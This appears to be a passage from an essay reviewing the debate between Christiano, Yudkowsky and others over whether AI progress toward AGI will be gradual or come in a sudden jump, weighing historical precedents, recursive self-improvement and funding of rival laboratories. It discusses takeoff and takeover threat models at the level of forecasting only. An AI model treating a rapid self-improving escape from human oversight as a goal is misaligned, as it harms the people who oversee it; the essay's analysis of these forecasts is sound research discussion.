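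Christiano, who said his knowledge of the subject wasn't deep, has guessed that about 10% of progress on algorithms for problems people care about comes from big jumps, measured on a logarithmic scale, and that the rest is relatively smooth. By that guess, if an algorithm became a million times faster, jumps would account for a factor of about four and smaller steps for a factor of 250,000. The two estimates of the Transformer's share of progress in language models, about a fifth and nearly three-quarters, are well above his figure, though much of the Transformer's benefit arrived gradually as developers used more compute.

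The model also assumes that crowding and the size of the gains are unrelated. One commenter argued that the size of the gains may determine how crowded a field becomes. A field with many small, profitable improvements attracts many people because ordinary researchers can make progress in it, while a field whose remaining improvements are few and large attracts only the handful who think they can find one. In that case, today's crowd shows that small gains are available, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a large one remains.

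### Has a valuable problem ever jumped?

Christiano has challenged people to test his view with examples. When someone remarked that a single paper can cut the compute needed to solve a problem by 20 orders of magnitude, he answered that he knew of very few cases where anyone had cared about the problem before the breakthrough.

Another commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay proposed a demanding test for precedents. A strong precedent would be an algorithm that typically reduced how fast the work grows with problem size and was also about 100 times faster on problems of the size people were already solving. A weaker precedent would be a single advance that was enough to make a whole field viable. The commenter thought public-key encryption was a probable example of the weaker kind, and the fast Fourier transform and the MP3 format were possible ones. Christiano replied that he knew of no strong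 example with significant economic effects. He said his view would change a lot if such examples were common, and even one would make him somewhat more sympathetic to fast takeoff.

The fast Fourier transform comes close to being a precedent for a large jump from a single algorithm. It reduced the number of operations needed for N readings from roughly N² to N log N, which made it about 100 times faster on a record of 1,000 readings, and scientists had cared about Fourier analysis for more than a century. The main doubt is whether 1,000 readings was a typical problem in 1965, since the full calculation had been so slow that many people used shortcuts instead.

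The other candidates do worse. Public-key encryption created a new capability, so there was no earlier algorithm to compare it with, and it had few customers in 1977. Turbo codes brought roughly 11 years' worth of progress at once to a crowded and valuable field, but they reduced the power needed by less than a factor of three. The 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT, one of the most studied problems in computing, have running times that grow much more slowly with problem size, but they are slower than existing methods on every problem that anyone could write down.

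### The Wright Flyer and the nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's best-known objection is that steady progress in a technology can produce a sudden change in its effects. One of his examples is the nuclear pile that physicists built at the University of Chicago. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that replace each old one. He pointed out that a pile behaves very differently at a factor of 1.001 than at 0.999. After 10,000 generations, 1,000 initial neutrons become about 22 million at the higher factor and essentially none at the lower.

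He thinks AI that improves AI could behave the same way. The process dies out if each improvement leads to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, and grows faster and faster if each leads to slightly more than one.

Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it, and that people would notice the mediocre kind. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but not about the length of the interval. The argument does not establish whether it would be five years or five days.

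His other favourite example is the Wright brothers, whose earlier machines were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Christiano answered that engineers had to make the Flyer much better before it mattered, and that aviation became an industry while they did so. The first non-stop Atlantic crossing came sixteen years after the first flight. AI Impacts has suggested that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value and then improves quickly, though it hadn't checked this rigorously.

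Christiano finds nuclear weapons the hardest precedent to explain away. He noted that the Manhattan Project took years and the equivalent of tens of billions of dollars, and that the United States accounted for about 35% of world munitions spending at the time. The bomb therefore came from the country best able to afford such a gamble, and it needed years more development before it was clearly a cheaper way to destroy things. Even so, he called the case the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI.

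Yudkowsky also asked for examples of a nearly complete idea that had a sizeable fraction of the complete idea's effect. He could think of no cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. AI coding tools are a better case for Christiano. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent about $4.4 billion on them the year before spending reached $34 billion, so the weaker versions already earned 13% as much. Anyone watching the market had only about a year's warning.

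### Why humans and chimpanzees are a disputed precedent

Yudkowsky's most important example comes from biology. Chimpanzee and human brains are similar in many ways, but only humans build nuclear plants. He concludes that a small change in design can greatly expand what a mind can do, because abilities that evolved for chipping stone and outwitting rivals also worked for physics.

Christiano replies with another form of the argument from neglect. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology or do science, so it could easily leave large improvements unused. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and will take such improvements as soon as they find them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that spends years improving its products without a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally creates one, but a company that cared about profit would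 have had one from the start.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has also studied the biology, doubts that the human brain contains a major new algorithm. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he pointed out that primates pack more neurons into a given mass of brain than most mammals do. The human cerebral cortex has about three times as many neurons as an elephant's but half the mass. This looks more like better hardware than better software. He admitted that the explanation was not fully satisfying, partly because brain size accounts for only a minority of the genetic influences on human cognitive ability.

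Christiano's reply seems to weaken the chimpanzee example as a forecast of how AI companies will progress, but it doesn't show that no comparable improvement exists. Companies can't adopt a small change that makes a system ten times more useful until someone has thought of it.

### Where does a field end?

A commenter on the 2021 conversations raised a problem with the word "field". Almost no one was working on powered flight when the Wright brothers began, but the wider field of flight, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. If a small group reached AGI through some unexpected "Technology X", a defender of the argument from neglect could say afterwards that AI had been crowded but Technology X had not. The argument would then fit any outcome, so it would be useless as a forecast.

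The replies partly clarified what counts as a field. Christiano said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at a task people care about a lot, even a task as broad as making money. On this view, the field is everyone working on the task, by any method. He accepted that such overtaking sometimes happens but thought it accounted for a minority of progress. Another participant observed that progress should be jumpier in narrow fields than in broad ones, because the jumps in many narrow fields average out. The commenter found this helpful but replied that a few fields matter far more than the rest. For example, the Manhattan Project might have been the jump that mattered even if it barely moved the average across all military technology.

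A third person compared the problem to judging startups. Successful ones make investors rich, but judging startups as a group requires counting the failures too. If startups as a group earned 100% a year while other companies earned 5%, investors would clearly be greatly undervaluing neglected ideas. If startups earned 10%, the difference would look like an ordinary reward for taking risks.

AlexNet is an awkward case for Christiano's rule, because a neglected method took over an established task within about two years. He could fairly reply that the commercial stakes in 2012 were tiny by current standards.

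An exchange about EfficientZero shows how hard any such rule can be to apply. This system, published in 2021, learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames each and scored 2.7 to 2.8 times as high as the previous best. Yudkowsky first thought it might falsify Christiano's view, because it came from the part of AI he considered closest to AGI. By one outside estimate, the older method would have needed about four times as many frames to match it.

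Christiano answered that progress on the same test had been roughly fourfold and then twofold in the preceding years, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising. He added that nobody had worked very hard on the test since the system that EfficientZero improved on. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive advance might also come in an area that few people had worked on for two years. His reply seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the argument, because the part of AI that turns out to matter may not be crowded even if the field as a whole is.

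### New ideas as a change of slope

The same commenter then offered a compromise. Turning a completely new idea into a working system can take a lot of work, so the first version is often only slightly better than the old method. The record barely jumps when the new method arrives, but progress is faster afterwards. Most of the graph looks smooth, but extending the old trend past the new idea underestimates later progress.

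Christiano found this broadly compatible with his own view, except that he thought a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. He described two curves, with the new one starting lower and crossing the old one later. The time between is a warning, and its length is easy to calculate:

warning time = doublings the new method is behind ÷ difference in doublings per year

Suppose an incumbent method doubles in performance every two years, and a rival that is 100 times worse doubles every six months. The rival starts 6.6 doublings behind and gains 1.5 doublings a year, so it overtakes the incumbent after about 4.4 years. If the rival doubled every month, it would overtake in about seven months.

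A critic of gradualism argued that change could be more abrupt when a new method starts out worse than existing ones. Few people invest in a method while it is inferior, so many easy improvements remain when money finally arrives. The critic said early cars, for example, got little attention compared with horses. Another critic said that looking only at the best technology of each period is misleading for the same reason. Engineers didn't develop cars by improving horses, so someone who studied only the best personal transport of 1880 would have overlooked the technology that replaced it.

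On the other side, a participant suggested that new ideas often just keep an existing trend going. Chip designers repeatedly ran into limits on how small they could make transistors and found ways around them, and the long-run trend hardly changed. How often a new idea changes the trend is an empirical question, but it evidently happens in crowded fields too, since reasoning models roughly doubled the rate of progress on Epoch AI's index.

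### What can bridges and ships say about AGI?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned the use of historical surveys altogether. There may be an undiscovered algorithm that could do science as well as a person on modest computers. Whether it exists is a fact about mathematics and the physical world, and he couldn't see why that should affect how quickly people built longer bridges or larger ships, or why a long list of such cases should make anyone confident that there is no such algorithm.

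Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky record several replies. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested that the cases show how easy the world is to understand and exploit, and how competitive innovation is. If the world were full of simple, powerful secrets, inventors would presumably have made more enormous leaps by now. Shulman added that the value of the technologies explored so far, including past computer science, has not been concentrated in a few ideas. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, thought the surveys addressed a simpler question, namely how often someone finds a trick that improves something enormously when people put a lot of effort into improving it. On this view, comparing bridges with AI requires only that people put a lot of effort into improving both.

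Yudkowsky was unconvinced. He imagined someone at the dawn of humanity measuring how high different species could fly and using the variation to estimate the chance that one of them would leave the atmosphere.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took a middle position, which *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises. He agreed that specific knowledge about a technology, where it exists, should outweigh a historical average. Nuclear weapons used entirely new physics, so people had a reason to expect a jump before the first test. He saw no equally good reason to expect one in AI, so he started from the 24% rate of big jumps that Sempere had found in a list of technologies and lowered it, perhaps to about 5%. AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion about AGI. It thought any particular large jump was unlikely by default, and it found the arguments for treating AGI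 as an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

Bensinger's objection is stronger against the existing surveys than against surveys in principle, because the existing ones cover many physical objects and almost no software. A survey of algorithms that people had worked hard to improve would be much better evidence. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the closest to this, algorithms commonly improved in large, infrequent leaps on the worst-case measure.

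### A jump as a separate improbable event

Shulman expects AI progress to accelerate wildly at some point, because AI systems will help design better chips and better AI. He argues that this feedback does not require a sudden algorithmic leap. Predicting that one discovery will also produce an unprecedented jump just as the feedback begins adds a "separate, additional miracle", so forecasters should give that scenario a lower probability.

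As a hypothetical example, if a sufficiently large leap happens about once in 50 years and the crucial period lasts two years, the chance that one falls within that period is about 4%.

The calculation assumes that the two events are independent, which Yudkowsky would deny. If the leap starts the feedback, they arrive together and there is no coincidence to explain. Leaps might also become more frequent during the crucial period. If AI made research ten times faster, a leap that used to come once in 50 years might come once in five. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest against people who expect both a leap and feedback that begins with current methods, and weaker against those who think current methods will stall without a leap.

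Shulman also said that sudden, very large improvements in automated programming or on the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, would persuade him that the world was more like Yudkowsky's picture. The improvements would have to come from one local discovery with much more impact than the Transformer, not from larger budgets. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more likely on his own view than on Christiano's, but he didn't predict it within three years or think that it needed a discovery so much bigger than the Transformer.

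Reasoning models appeared almost exactly three years later and partly fit Shulman's description, since they greatly improved results in contest mathematics. But their overall gain, equivalent to about ten times more compute, was similar to the lower estimates for the Transformer and well below the higher ones, so it falls short of the sign he described.

Shulman did better on where the money would come from. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI from having much effect on the economy before AGI, and Shulman replied with a list of large, lightly regulated industries, including warehouses, manufacturing and sales. He described the internal work of software development as almost entirely unregulated. Software has since become one of the first industries where AI earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

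### Does money reach a rival method in time?

In describing his picture of two crossing curves, Christiano wrote that nobody in a small area pays attention to a new method until it overtakes the incumbent. In large areas, he wrote, people usually notice well before that and invest in it a significant fraction of what the incumbent receives.

Several laboratories that hope to replace or go beyond current methods allow a rough check:

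| Laboratory | Aim | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | An undisclosed approach, led by AlexNet's co-creator Ilya Sutskever | $1 billion in September 2024 and a reported $2 billion in April 2025 |
| Liquid AI | Models that use much less of the Transformer's attention, or none | $250 million in December 2024 |
| Inception | Language models that use diffusion to write many words at once | $50 million in November 2025 |
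| AMI Labs | Systems that learn to predict the physical world, led by Yann LeCun | About $1 billion in March 2026 |

Christiano was right that money would arrive early. Two of the laboratories raised a billion dollars or more with little or nothing to sell, even though none of these methods has overtaken the leading language models. But the investments total only about $4.3 billion over a year and a half, or 1.4% of the $300 billion or more that a few large companies spend on AI infrastructure in one year.

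That comparison is somewhat unfair to him. Much of the infrastructure serves customers rather than research, and the large companies also study alternatives. Google, for example, demonstrated a diffusion language model in May 2025. Investment in a rival could also grow a great deal before it overtakes anything. So far, though, "a significant fraction" looks too optimistic, and in AlexNet's case most of the money came after it had won.

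Funding also gives outsiders less warning than the two-curve picture implies. Safe Superintelligence has published almost nothing about its methods, so outsiders can't plot its curve. Christiano had already noted that a private project might do 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, and that outsiders would then see a jump where insiders had seen steady progress. He thought such cases were becoming rarer.

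### The dispute after 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried for weeks to find something to bet on and mostly failed, because each thought his own view fitted ordinary events. They did give different odds that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

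Both men had thought the result unlikely, but it favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two. Someone who had thought them equally reliable on such questions should now favour him by about two to one, which is a modest change. The way it happened is less favourable to him, because the gold medals came ten months after the first reasoning models and followed steadily better systems from several companies. That looks more like faster gradual progress among many competitors than one group's sudden leap.

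Hanson argued again in 2023 that a sudden takeover would require several unlikely things to happen together, including one system improving much faster than all its rivals. The case for danger in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not depend on a sudden jump. Yudkowsky had already told Christiano in 2021 that a few years of rapid economic growth beforehand would not change the outcome.

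In 2025, Steven Byrnes defended the idea of a sudden jump more fully. He expects AGI to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, and not from language models. Because the brain needs only modest resources, he thinks such an algorithm could run on far less hardware than the leading companies now own. He guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate a version that barely seemed relevant from one far beyond human ability.

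Byrnes accepts that language modeling is a crowded field and may progress smoothly, but argues that the important work lies elsewhere. This is the Technology X objection with a specific candidate for X. His evidence is mainly the brain, which shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not that people could build one with so little trial and error. Most of the methods in this history, including neural networks, needed years of refinement after the central idea.

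Byrnes's estimate also overlaps with Christiano's figure for private projects. Several of the new laboratories are large enough or rich enough to employ thirty people, who could do 30 person-years of work in a year. If Byrnes is right about the amount of work, a jump could surprise almost everyone outside the laboratory, even though investors had funded it.
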